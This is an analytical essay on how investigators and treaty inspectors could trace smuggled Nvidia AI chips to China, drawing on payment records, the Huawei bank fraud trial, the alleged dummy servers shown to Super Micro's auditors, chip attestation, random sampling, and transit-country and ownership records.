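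The total was probably too small to cover all the hardware, so either the customers had paid only part of the price or other money was covering the rest. The 85 A100s in the Houston case were worth about $7,800 each. At that price, the 400 A100s that the Tampa group allegedly exported would have cost about $3.1 million, leaving less than $1 million for the ten supercomputers and 50 H200s in the exports that agents stopped.

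Comparing only countries would have shown nothing wrong in Greg Lui's case, because his payers were in a country where the goods were supposed to go. His company, Earthmade Computer, received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024, according to *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026). The Los Angeles Times describes the two as "shipment companies", and Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, calls them shipping companies. Freight firms don't normally pay for the cargo, so they were probably acting for someone else. But if they were trading companies that also arranged transport, their payments would look like those for an ordinary export sale.

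The link to China comes from a March 2024 email in which a co-conspirator allegedly told the Malaysian official that all 27 H100 servers had gone on to a buyer there. Lui had allegedly ordered the servers in January for about $7.6 million, and the packing list for Kuala Lumpur showed that they contained controlled GPUs. The two-month gap helps the prosecution because it leaves little room for the explanation that the customer told the truth at the time of export, installed the servers in Malaysia and only later decided to sell them.

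Those 27 servers account for about 2.5 per cent of the $300 million in goods that Lui allegedly smuggled. The Malaysian payments come to nearly 60 per cent, so the case for the scheme's scale depends much more on them. Some of the remainder may fall outside those ten months, since the alleged scheme began in 2023. The published accounts don't link any particular payment to the 27 servers or identify who supplied the two Malaysian companies with $176 million. American investigators would probably need records from Malaysian banks to trace the money back to China.

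### What Huawei told its banks

On 24 November 2026, in a case about telecoms equipment, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted the Chinese manufacturer Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and breaches of American sanctions on Iran, as the Hürriyet Daily News' *US jury convicts Huawei in fraud and trade secrets case* reports. For the bank fraud charges, prosecutors proved that Huawei had a hidden relationship with Skycom, a Hong Kong company that worked mainly in Iran.

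A Huawei group company owned Skycom until November 2007, when it transferred the shares to a supposed outsider. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2020) alleges that Huawei also controlled the new owner. Huawei then described Skycom as a local business partner. According to Business Standard's *Huawei convicted in US of aiding Iran, bank fraud*, Huawei also claimed to have begun restricting its Iranian business in 2011 and to have complied with sanctions.

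The payment records showed how much money moved, but not who owned Skycom. About $100 million of its transactions cleared through the United States between 2010 and 2014. At least $7.5 million went to a British staffing agency that provided engineers in Iran, according to Courthouse News, so a bank screening payments for Iranian names would have seen a British one. Ralph Nash, a former HSBC official, testified that the bank noticed only in 2016 that Huawei was paying staff and contractors in Iran and other sanctioned countries through agencies. HSBC asked for a written promise to stop, which Huawei signed in mid-2017, according to World Journal's *華為被控隱瞞與伊朗業務往來 前匯豐高層作證這麼說…*.

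To prove the deception, prosecutors compared Huawei's assurances to its banks with evidence of what the company knew. *Ex-HSBC Exec Tells Jury Huawei CFO Vouched For Iran Biz* (Bishop, 2026) reports a former HSBC executive's testimony that he thought the Iranian business was legitimate after a 2013 meeting with Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou. Jurors also heard admissions Meng made in a 2021 agreement under which prosecutors later dropped the charges against her. Converge Digest quotes the agreement, in which she accepted that Huawei had controlled Skycom's operations in Iran, its significant decisions and its owner.

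Huawei's lawyers argued that the banks knew about Iran, accepted the risk and competed for the business. *Huawei's Iran Dealings Were No Secret To Banks, Jury Hears* (Bishop, 2026) reports that they showed jurors a large set of documents to support this. Senior bankers had testified that two of Huawei's largest banks kept it as a client after it denied press reports about Iran (MLex, *HSBC, StanChart kept Huawei as client after it denied Iran reports*). A banker who had known the truth would also have had good reason to claim that Huawei had fooled him. The jury still convicted Huawei of bank fraud. Jurors don't publish reasons, so an outsider can't tell how far they relied on the bankers, the ownership papers or Meng. Huawei expects to appeal.

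A chip smuggler could similarly argue that the seller knew where the servers were going. That might defeat a charge of defrauding the seller, but it wouldn't excuse exporting without a licence. The harder part for an accusing state would be finding evidence as good as the prosecution's in Brooklyn. The prosecutors had bankers who could testify in New York and an admission from a senior executive, and they called more than 60 witnesses across the whole case, according to The Standard's *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* (2026). Even so, the verdict came roughly twelve to sixteen years after Skycom's transactions.

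### Innocent mismatches

In many lawful sales, the payer is neither the consignee nor the declared user. For example, a Japanese company might build a data centre in Malaysia, pay its suppliers from a finance office in Hong Kong, and ask the American seller to send the servers to a forwarder near Kuala Lumpur. The seller's books would show goods going to a Malaysian freight company that paid nothing and money arriving from Hong Kong, much like the ALX pattern. The same mismatch would recur with every order, so 21 mismatched shipments wouldn't be 21 independent pieces of evidence. An investigator could distinguish such a sale from smuggling by checking whether the Malaysian user exists, whether it belongs to the group that paid, and whether its building holds the servers.

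When a purchase is financed, payment records may name a bank or leasing company instead of the customer. Under a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay once the seller presents certain documents, usually including an invoice and a transport document. The buyer's name may be missing from the transfer, but it will appear in the application for the credit. A leasing company may also buy servers and rent them to the user. The contracts normally explain these arrangements, but banks paying under a letter of credit check the documents, not the goods, so convincing false documents would be enough to release the money.

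How much a payment mismatch proves depends on how common diversion is. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that smugglers divert 100 of 10,000 server exports. The payer doesn't match the buyer named in the papers for 80 of the diverted exports and a tenth of the honest ones. Checking for mismatches would then flag 80 diverted exports and 990 honest ones, so only about one in thirteen flagged exports would be diverted.

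Suppose an officer visits the declared customers in those sales and finds nobody at the address in half of the diverted cases and one in 200 of the honest ones. About 40 diverted exports and five honest ones would remain, so nearly nine in ten would be crimes. This is why the missing company in Singapore adds so much to the evidence from the ALX payments. The calculation assumes that the two signs are independent among honest sales, which may not hold for a young company that has just moved office and still relies on its parent to pay its bills.

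Payments in instalments are harder to match to invoices. A customer may pay a deposit with the order, more before shipment and the balance after delivery, or settle several invoices at once. Bank fees and currency conversion also change the amounts. Twenty incoming payments can be combined in over a million ways. If the amounts are irregular and total $100 million, some combination will come within a few hundred dollars of almost any large invoice by chance. A match found by trying combinations is therefore weak evidence unless a payment reference or a message names the invoice.

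### Payments that investigators can't see

Cash avoids the banks, but it is hard to use for purchases this large. The price of Lui's 27 servers would weigh about 76 kilograms in $100 notes, and a large manufacturer would expect a bank transfer. Cash suits smaller jobs, such as the relabelling for which Gong allegedly paid one of the New Jersey workers. Cryptocurrency can move millions more easily. Many cryptocurrencies have a public ledger that shows the amount and time of each payment but not the account holders' names, so an investigator may need an exchange's customer records to identify them. If the front company then pays the manufacturer in dollars, the hidden payments are those between the front company and the final user, which an accusing state most needs to trace.

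The parties may not need to send money across a border. A user in China could pay renminbi into a broker's account there, and the broker could pay the same value in dollars from an account in Malaysia. Malaysian bank records would then show a local company spending money it already held, so a Chinese purchase could look Malaysian throughout. Nothing in the public file suggests that Lui's payers did this.

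American investigators have an advantage with dollar payments because many of them pass through a US bank even when both parties are abroad, as Skycom's did. Records of a renminbi payment between companies in Shenzhen and Hong Kong would normally be held by banks that an American court can't easily force to produce them. Other states would be in an even weaker position, since they might depend on Washington to share the dollar records, and the accused state could object that Washington had chosen which ones to share.

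### What a payment can support

Payment records are most useful for identifying the buyer. They can also show what a broker knew. A broker who takes money from Shenzhen but names a Singapore customer to the seller will struggle to claim that he believed his own paperwork. In a treaty case, the broker's knowledge would matter less than the payer's identity. A transfer from a ministry's account would be strong evidence that the state was responsible, but the published cases contain no such transfer. Although an FBI official accused Lui of selling to the Chinese government, the only payers made public in that scheme are two Malaysian companies.

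Payments are also a better guide to scale than orders, which are easy to place. In the case against Zheng, Kelly and English, the Justice Department alleges that English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company, and that 600 of them contained a controlled chip. The order shows what he was trying to obtain, and a matching payment would show that someone had the money to buy it. The payment could also cover network equipment, freight and the broker's margin, so an investigator would still need prices and invoices to work out the number of chips.

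Customers often pay before the goods move, so a payment is poor evidence that the goods arrived. In bank records, a transfer for the A100s that left Florida would look the same as one for the H200s that agents stopped. A final instalment is better evidence if it was due only once the customer had accepted the servers, but the customer's agent could have accepted them in Kuala Lumpur. None of these payments would show that the chips were running. Regular payments for electricity, cooling and repairs might, but a data centre in China would make them to Chinese companies through Chinese banks.

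## Serial numbers, inspections and dummy servers

Bank records may show who paid for a server, but somebody usually has to visit the buyer to check whether the server is still there. In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer sent auditors to a customer's warehouses in August 2025, and its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers there, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say the auditors were shown non-working copies and that the real servers had already gone to China.

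### How a serial number ties a machine to a sale

An invoice shows how many servers a company sold, and serial numbers identify the individual machines. The manufacturer gives each server its own number, prints it on a sticker for the case and usually on another for the box, and files it with the customer's order. If one of the servers later turns up in Shenzhen, the manufacturer can look up who bought it. The chips inside have their own serial numbers, stored electronically, and a careful builder also records which chips went into which server. Stickers are easy to read and remove, but reading the chips' stored numbers requires a working machine.

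In a post-shipment inspection, the inspector takes a list of what the seller delivered and looks for those items at the declared address. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how a government officer or an accredited auditor could do this. Before the visit, the buyer would supply its end-use statement, an inventory with serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the logs of what arrived. The inspector would then check the serial numbers on a random sample of machines against those reported to BIS, take photographs stamped with the time and place, and record any discrepancies.

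The inspector can't do this without a reliable list, and BIS often lacks one. Its licence applications and export filings give the total shipped over time, which may differ from what is on site on a given day. Avellar and Grunewald add that American record-keeping rules don't generally require inventory logs, although BIS does require them from data centres that hold a special authorisation. BIS had even less information in the Super Micro case. Tom's Hardware reports that the buyer was in Thailand, where sales needed no licence at the time, and many of the servers went first to Super Micro's own facilities in Taiwan. Super Micro probably had the best list of what the buyer should have had.

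### The sales to Company-1

An indictment unsealed on 19 March 2026 calls the buyer Company-1. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) states that the manufacturer is not a defendant. Sun has pleaded guilty, but Liaw denies the charges and awaits trial, so the account below is still the prosecution's version.

According to the Justice Department, Liaw and Chang directed executives of Company-1 to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 from there. A logistics company then moved them from Super Micro's boxes into unmarked ones and shipped them to China. The defendants and their brokers allegedly used encrypted messages to discuss how many servers to order and where in China to deliver them.

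Company-1 spent $99.7 million with Super Micro in the 2024 financial year, which already made it the company's eleventh-largest customer, according to Gerut's *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (2026). The $2.5 billion it spent over 2024 and 2025 was one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

At the price in Lui's purchase order, the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically trace to China would be about 1,800 machines, though newer models probably cost more. They were shipped between late April and mid-May 2025, which fits a deadline Liaw had mentioned in January. He texted an executive at Company-1 that month, "We need to speed these up before May 13!", evidently referring to the start date of the AI Diffusion Rule. A few days later he offered to ship 512 B200 chips, enough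 for 64 servers, by February. An honest customer in Thailand would also have wanted its servers before a licence rule took effect, so the rush alone is weak evidence of smuggling.

Super Micro's compliance staff responded to the growth in orders by holding shipments and beginning audits, but Liaw and Chang took steps to lift the holds, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The leases addressed the obvious question of where a little-known company would install billions of dollars of hardware. An auditor could have tested them by calling the landlord or visiting the building.

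A simple enquiry like this did raise doubts in the case against Zheng, Kelly and English. According to the Justice Department, the seller's staff found it "odd" that nobody from the supposed Thai buyer was copied into the emails, and the chip maker then tried and failed to verify the buyer. Company-1 was harder to catch this way because it was a real company with warehouses, and its executives, who were allegedly part of the scheme, could respond to enquiries.

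### Two audits and a government visit

In late 2024, when Super Micro's compliance team began an audit of Company-1, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from the company's own staff to carry it out. If so, the man responsible for the sales chose the person who would check them, and no test of the hardware could have made up for that.

Super Micro planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. Sun allegedly estimated that staging the warehouses would take about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus to carry workers between the hotel and the warehouse. The group put dummy servers, which were nonworking physical replicas, in Super Micro's boxes. The group may have had plenty of genuine boxes, since the real servers had left for China in unmarked ones. During the audit, Gerut reports, Super Micro's compliance worker was off site "enjoying entertainment"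 at Company-1's expense.

It is less clear who produced the 2,107 figure. EconoTimes attributes it to the compliance team, while Gerut takes it from a text in which Sun told Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. If the worker was elsewhere, Company-1's people may have done the counting. The Justice Department refers to thousands of dummies over the whole scheme, but Gerut puts the number staged for this audit in the hundreds. If hundreds is right, some of the boxes were empty or held real servers, or the auditors counted some more than once. Auditors who visit three warehouses one after another give their hosts time to move boxes between them.

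The audit also counted too few servers to show where Company-1's purchases were. Even at $500,000 a server, $2.5 billion would buy 5,000 machines, so the audit probably covered less than half of what Company-1 bought over the two years. The false leases may have explained the rest.

Liaw replied to Sun's text with "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders days later. Prosecutors cite this as evidence that he knew the audit was a sham, but he might have written the same words if he believed that his eleventh-largest customer had just passed an audit.

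The Commerce Department sent its own inspector in December 2025. On 18 December, the day before the visit, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the dummies from August. According to the Justice Department, they unboxed the dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach the labels and serial-number stickers on the machines and their boxes, and repacked them. Tom's Hardware describes workers moving the stickers from the real servers to the dummies, but prosecutors say those servers had already left. The dummies had apparently passed in August, so the brokers most likely changed the labels because the Commerce Department's list had different serial numbers.

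At the inspection, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking names against a list of representatives submitted beforehand, which might have exposed him. But Company-1 could have put a false name on that list, so the officer would also have needed to see identification or call the law firm.

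Rybicki, an outside commentator, told Fortune (2026) that the staging was a "Potemkin warehouse" that compliance staff apparently hadn't detected. That is a little unfair to them, since they had held shipments and asked for audits. Their main difficulty was that senior colleagues with a stake in the sales could allegedly overrule the holds and arrange the visits.

### Why the dummies could pass

The published accounts don't include either inspector's checklist, but the group presumably expected checks of boxes, labels, serial numbers and the machines' appearance, since it prepared all of these to look right. The table compares those checks with stricter ones.

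| Check | What happens with a dummy server | How a smuggler could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Counting boxes | Passes | Nothing more needed |
| Matching stickers to the sales list | Passes once someone has copied or moved the stickers | Nothing more needed |
| Photographing the machines | Passes if the replica looks right | Nothing more needed |
| Visiting without notice | Fails if the dummies aren't ready | Keep labelled dummies in place all year |
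| Inspector picks the boxes | Passes if the inspector only looks at them | Label every dummy |
| Switching machines on | Fails | Fit an ordinary computer inside the case |
| Reading chip numbers by software | Fails | Install software that displays false numbers |
| Cryptographic check of the chip | Fails | Forward the question to a real chip elsewhere |
| Measuring electricity and heat | Fails, if the buyer claims the machine is running | Fit an electric heater |
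| Calling in a chip at short notice | Fails | Fly the real chip back |

A dummy server can pass any visual check because anyone who knows what the inspector will look at can copy it. A photograph shows the same sticker the inspector saw, but someone can examine it later and might notice a torn label or the same scratch on two supposedly different machines.

An inspector who arrived unannounced would probably have found the wrong serial numbers or no servers at all, since the group allegedly needed about 100 people for the August audit and was still changing stickers the day before the December one. But an American official working abroad normally needs the host government's consent, and a company auditor needs the customer's, so either is likely to give somebody notice.

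Avellar and Grunewald discuss video inspections as a cheaper substitute, but worry that a buyer could replace the live video with an AI-generated one. The Super Micro group wouldn't have needed to do this, because genuine live video of its warehouses would have shown rows of Super Micro boxes with the right serial numbers.

### Testing the chip instead of the label

Switching on one of these dummies would have exposed them, because they didn't work. A better-funded smuggler could put a cheap computer inside the case, so that the fans turn and the screen lists eight H200s with the expected serial numbers. Inspectors therefore need to run a test that only the real chip can pass.

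Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can provide evidence of their identity through a process called attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the chips' security, explains how it works. Nvidia builds a secret key into each chip's hardware and issues a certificate for it. The chip combines this secret with measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that runs it, to create another key, which it uses to sign a report about itself. The verifier checks the certificate and signature, then compares the report's 64 records, which include fingerprints of the firmware and settings, with a list of approved values. Nvidia designed attestation so that customers could trust rented machines with confidential data, but it would also help an inspector, because anyone who sees a sticker can copy it, while the secret key stays inside the chip.

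The inspector can stop a smuggler from replaying an earlier report by sending a new random number with each request, which the chip must include in its signed report. A dummy connected to the internet could still pass the request to the real chip in China and return its signature, so the inspector should disconnect the machine from every network and bring the checking equipment. Even then, a valid signature only proves that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product. To tie it to a particular sale, the inspector needs the manufacturer's record of which chips went into which order.

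Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and attestation of a powered-on chip as confirmation. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but the Super Micro case suggests a much lower rating for inspections that only check labels.

Testing thousands of servers this way would take weeks, because each one needs a heavy-duty power supply and time to start, but a modest random sample is usually enough. If a buyer has diverted a tenth of its servers and replaced them with dummies, the chance that 30 servers picked at random are all genuine is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. The inspector would therefore catch the buyer about 96 times in 100. A sample of 30 works about as well for 100,000 servers as for 2,107, because the chance depends on the share of dummies and hardly at all on the total. This works only if the inspector picks the servers, since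 the buyer would pick 30 real ones. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the real machines had left the warehouses, so testing almost any box there would have revealed a dummy.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes both counting chips by their unique identifiers and comparing a data centre's expected electricity use with its actual use. The electricity check is meant to find undeclared chips, which would push consumption above the expected level, whereas dummy servers would leave it below. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so the chips in 2,107 H100 servers would need nearly 12 megawatts at full load, roughly the average demand of 10,000 American homes. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat, and the cooling equipment needed to remove it is hard to hide or fake.

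None of this would have worked in Company-1's warehouses, because the company claimed only to be storing the servers there, and a server in a box uses no electricity. Electricity use would have been a good test of the data-centre space in the leases. Long storage is a reason for suspicion, since AI chips lose value quickly and few buyers would want hundreds of millions of dollars' worth sitting idle. But an honest company might have its servers delivered months before its building had power.

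Another option, proposed by Avellar and Grunewald, is for officials to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, where staff would check them for swapped labels and replicas. They argue that the burden would be small, because data centres already remove faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one group of 1,056. But the deadline may not stop a smuggler with a cooperative customer from bringing back one or two chips, since a flight from southern China to Bangkok takes a few hours, though bringing back 50 would be much harder.

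### What exposed the dummies

The public evidence of the dummy servers is mainly surveillance footage of people changing the labels, which is hard to explain innocently, and messages describing the preparations for the audit. Sun and the others were careful about what the inspectors would see but apparently overlooked the cameras in the room.

The Justice Department's announcement doesn't explain what first made investigators suspicious, who gave them the footage, or whether the Commerce officer noticed anything wrong. It refers only to "an attempt to pass" the inspection, so the case isn't good evidence that the inspection detected the dummies. But an inspection can create evidence of a deception even if it doesn't detect it. This one forced the group to handle the dummies in front of a camera and led Sun to make what prosecutors say were false statements to a federal officer, as The Indian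 Express reports.

Without the footage and the messages, the defence could have used the visits to argue that Company-1 had kept its purchases, because Super Micro's file would have contained an audit recording 2,107 servers as present. If the real servers held eight chips each, that count would have credited the buyer with 16,856 chips that, on the prosecution's account, were somewhere else. A state accused of hiding chips could use a passed inspection in the same way. Treaty inspectors would therefore need to record how they identified each machine, so that others could tell whether they had checked the chips or only the labels.

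### Absent from one place, present in another

A dummy server is strong evidence that the declared owner is hiding something, but much weaker evidence of where the real machine went. The owner might have sold it to a neighbour, moved it to an undeclared building in the same country, or passed it to a broker who sent it to a third country. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from the time they leave the factory until they are destroyed. These checks could show that many chips had gone missing, but not, by themselves, who had them.

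In the New York case, the connection to China depends on other evidence, including messages about delivery locations in China. The dummies don't show who received the real servers or what happened to those that prosecutors haven't specifically traced to China. The replicas in Southeast Asia also don't weaken Alibaba's denial.

To prove that a server is in China, someone has to identify it there. Even if its sticker is gone, the numbers and keys stored in its chips remain, and a person with access to the running machine could compare them with the manufacturer's sales records. A photograph of a sticker in a Chinese data centre would be weaker evidence, since a forger can copy a serial number there as easily as in Thailand. The photograph could still be useful if inspectors had recorded the same number at the declared address. Two servers shouldn't share a serial number, so at least one of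 the labels must be false, and an inspector could go back and test the server at the declared address.

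## Resale and leasing records in transit countries

When a server disappears from its declared address, the next records of it are usually in the country where it disappeared. If a buyer in Kuala Lumpur sends 100 servers on to China, Malaysian customs may have an export entry, a local freight company will have a collection order, and a landlord will know that the hall is empty. American investigators need Malaysia's help to get any of this evidence. In the Lui case, an email about one shipment partly made up for the lack of such evidence. In the Houston case, the published information traces the "adapters" sent to Canada only as far as Toronto.

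One order can leave records in two transit countries, because a company may buy through an office in Singapore and install the servers in Malaysia. G4Media's *China a ocolit interdicțiile americane pentru a obține cipuri Nvidia* reports that Nvidia billed 22 per cent of one quarter's revenue to Singapore, and that Nvidia said this reflected billing addresses, not delivery addresses. An investigator who counted chips from invoices billed to Singapore would include many that never went there.

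### Charges in Singapore and an inquiry in Malaysia

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip that someone had redirected servers containing Nvidia chips from Malaysia to unknown locations. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men, including managers of Aperia Cloud Services, with fraud for allegedly lying to the suppliers about where the servers would end up.

According to G4Media, Singapore's foreign ministry said that the country follows multilateral export-control regimes, not unilateral American measures, but would act firmly against deception. The prosecutors therefore have to prove that the men deceived the suppliers, which requires the end-user statements and evidence that the men knew these were false. They don't have to prove that the servers reached China, so even a conviction might give an accusing state little evidence of where the chips are. G4Media's November 2025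 account mentions no trial or verdict.

Malaysia's trade ministry investigated whether a Chinese company had trained large language models on Nvidia servers in Malaysia, and whether this broke any Malaysian law. In July 2025 the ministry also announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia, would need a permit. The rule makes an undeclared shipment an offence in Malaysia, which gives Malaysian officials their own reason to collect evidence, even though a smuggler who declares the chips as ordinary parts won't apply for a permit.

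Malaysia may soon have better records. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then look for data centres that use far less power than their imported chips should draw, without visiting every site.

### The Taiwanese indictment

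Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, could reach more of the supply chain than their counterparts in Singapore, because the supplier's subsidiary, the distributor, the buyer and the customs office were all in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists eight defendants, while Stan's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (2026) lists nine, probably because it includes a defendant whom prosecutors charged separately with siphoning money from a distributor. The other eight are charged with breach of trust and forgery. The nine include an employee of Nvidia's Taiwan operation and two from Super Micro.

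Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* describes the checks that the group allegedly evaded. Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold B300 servers only to approved buyers, who had to sign an agreement not to pass the chips to customers in China. An order of eight or more servers was supposed to trigger an on-site inspection. Flying Tiger Tech, a Taiwanese trading firm, obtained approval and declared that it would install 130 servers in Taiwan for its own use. Albatron Technology, a Super Micro distributor, placed the order on its behalf, which reportedly kept Super Micro from looking closely at Flying Tiger. The order was about 16 times the inspection threshold, so either nobody inspected the site or the inspection failed.

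Customs officers intercepted 56 of the servers, which were declared for export to Japan. The supplier's records listed the servers as staying in Taiwan, so Taiwanese prosecutors could compare the two sets of records without any evidence from China. A change in the buyer's plans might explain one such shipment, but the buyer would have to identify a Japanese customer.

The evidence for the other 74 servers, which would hold 592 chips at eight per server, is less clear. According to EconoTimes, the indictment alleges that they entered China. Stan says they left Taiwan and passed through China, Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong before reaching their buyers. Neither explains how prosecutors arrived at 74, which is also 130 minus 56. Taiwanese customs records could show that 74 servers left, but proof of arrival would have to come from a carrier, a customs office along the route, or someone involved.

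### Four outcomes with similar papers

The American seller's file may be the same whether the buyer smuggled the servers, sold them to a neighbour, rented them out or never received them. It would contain an order, an end-user statement naming a Malaysian company, and perhaps a payment. The table lists the records that could show which of these happened.

| What happened to the servers | Records that could show it | Who holds them | How the records could mislead |
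|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled onward | Export entry, waybill, warehouse collection order | Customs, carrier and warehouse in the transit country | The exporter describes the servers as other goods |
| Resold locally | Second invoice, payment, new owner's inventory | The two companies and their banks | The second buyer is a front, and the servers have left |
| Kept and rented to a foreign user | Chip inventory, electricity bills, customer contract, login records | Data-centre operator | The customer named in the contract is an intermediary |
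| Never delivered | Cancelled order, refund, absence of an import entry | Seller, bank, customs | The seller shipped to a different address |

An accusing state would have to rule out the last three outcomes before it could use the seller's file as evidence of the first. Non-delivery should be the easiest to check, because the seller knows whether it shipped the chips. It is harder to check when outsiders have only the order, as with the $100 million of chips that Hsu agreed to buy and apparently never received.

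Local resale is harder to check. A Malaysian company that bought too many servers can lawfully sell the surplus to another Malaysian company, and until November 2026 it needed no American licence to do so if the new owner had no disqualifying links. The new owner can sell them again, so an investigator has to follow every sale and cannot trace the servers past the first company that has closed or kept no accounts. The original buyer may have told the truth when it placed the order.

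A buyer can also split a single purchase, for example by installing 60 servers, selling 20 locally and sending 20 to China. Finding the 60 in a data centre would disprove a claim that the company was merely a front, but wouldn't account for the other 40. The buyer in the Super Micro case may be an example, since prosecutors specifically trace only part of its purchases to China.

### Buyers with Chinese owners

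Some buyers don't need false papers because they can buy the chips legally. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, a November 2026 investigation, identifies two California suppliers with Chinese owners. One is RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is based in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so its ownership appears in public filings. Nvidia counts its sales to RiCloud as US sales.

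In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company that had mainly sold whisky. The price was almost 200 times Agencia's 2025 net income of $609,000. Agencia had announced in February that it was moving into data centres, and CBS News reported that it made its data-centre commitments after Yuxing's chairman also became Agencia's chairman. The US government hasn't accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing. Still, an investigator would give a lease between companies with the same chairman less weight than one between strangers, because neither side has much reason to dispute its contents. A landlord's or power company's records would be better evidence that the 300 servers were at the location given in the lease.

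The other supplier, Aivres, makes servers and used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. It changed its name after Washington put Inspur group companies on a trade blacklist in March 2023. A New York Times analysis of trade records, cited by CBS News, found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300. These went to two companies in Malaysia, Megaspeed and Aolani, which provided cloud services to the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance.

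Whether sales like these need a licence can depend on who owns the buyer. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that an exporter already needed a licence to sell to any company whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, wherever the company was. But ownership can be unclear. CBS News calls Inspur the parent of Aivres, while The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* reports that Inspur owns only a third of Aivres's parent. An accusing state would need share registers from the dates of the sales, and might find that a nominee held the shares.

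National sales figures can also fail to show where chips are. Nvidia used to report sales by the customer's billing address and now reports them by the location of the customer's headquarters. According to CBS News, this change in reporting added $7.9 billion to the 2024 sales attributed to China, although the chips themselves had not moved.

Megaspeed is the hardest of these companies to classify. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia*, traces it to an offshore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, set up in Singapore in 2023. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), Megaspeed then bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, and it runs data centres in Malaysia. At about $43,000 a chip, the price in the Jakarta sale described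 below, that would be some 110,000 chips, far more than prosecutors have traced in any smuggling case.

American authorities spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. In late November 2026 the US government put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Megaspeed denies diverting chips. Blacklisting is an administrative decision that doesn't require proof at trial, so it's weaker evidence than a conviction.

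Two sets of records could settle most of the dispute. Ownership papers would help show whether 7Road still controlled Megaspeed when Megaspeed bought the chips, and so whether the purchases needed a licence. An inventory of the Malaysian data centres that checked each chip's identity electronically would show how many of the chips were still there. If nearly all were, the smuggling accusation would fail, though Chinese customers might still have been using them.

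### A chip in Jakarta with a user in Shanghai

The Wall Street Journal traced one such arrangement from the server maker to the user. Aivres sold 32 server racks, each with 72 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat bought them only after Aivres had helped it secure a client, the Shanghai AI start-up INF Tech. Workers were installing the racks in a building in Jakarta in October 2025, and INF was to use them to train AI models.

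The trade papers could all be accurate, since the racks went to Indonesia and Indosat owned them and intended to operate them there. An investigator could inspect the building, match every serial number and find nothing missing, even though INF had contracted for the computing power. The Journal found no evidence that the deal broke American law.

A Chinese company's use of chips abroad is easily mistaken for smuggling. PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up* describes the chips as having reached China, although the investigation it summarises puts them in Jakarta. A treaty inspector who made the same mistake would add to China's total about 2,300 chips that Indonesia might also have declared. If the treaty covered only chips on a state's own territory, China could truthfully leave them out of its declaration while a Chinese company trained models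 on them.

The data-centre operator has the records that link the chips to their user, such as the customer contract, invoices, and logs of who logged in and which programs they ran. Each of these records has limits. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that several customers may share the same machines, work may move between connected sites, and an intermediary may hide the real user. A login from Singapore might come from a Singaporean company or an engineer in Shanghai whose connection passes through Singapore.

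Network traffic may not help either. The Wall Street Journal has reported that some Chinese companies carry their data abroad in suitcases full of hard drives. Once the data is on site, the remaining traffic might be only a few commands and progress reports, so the airline ticket of the employee who brought the drives could be more useful than the network log.

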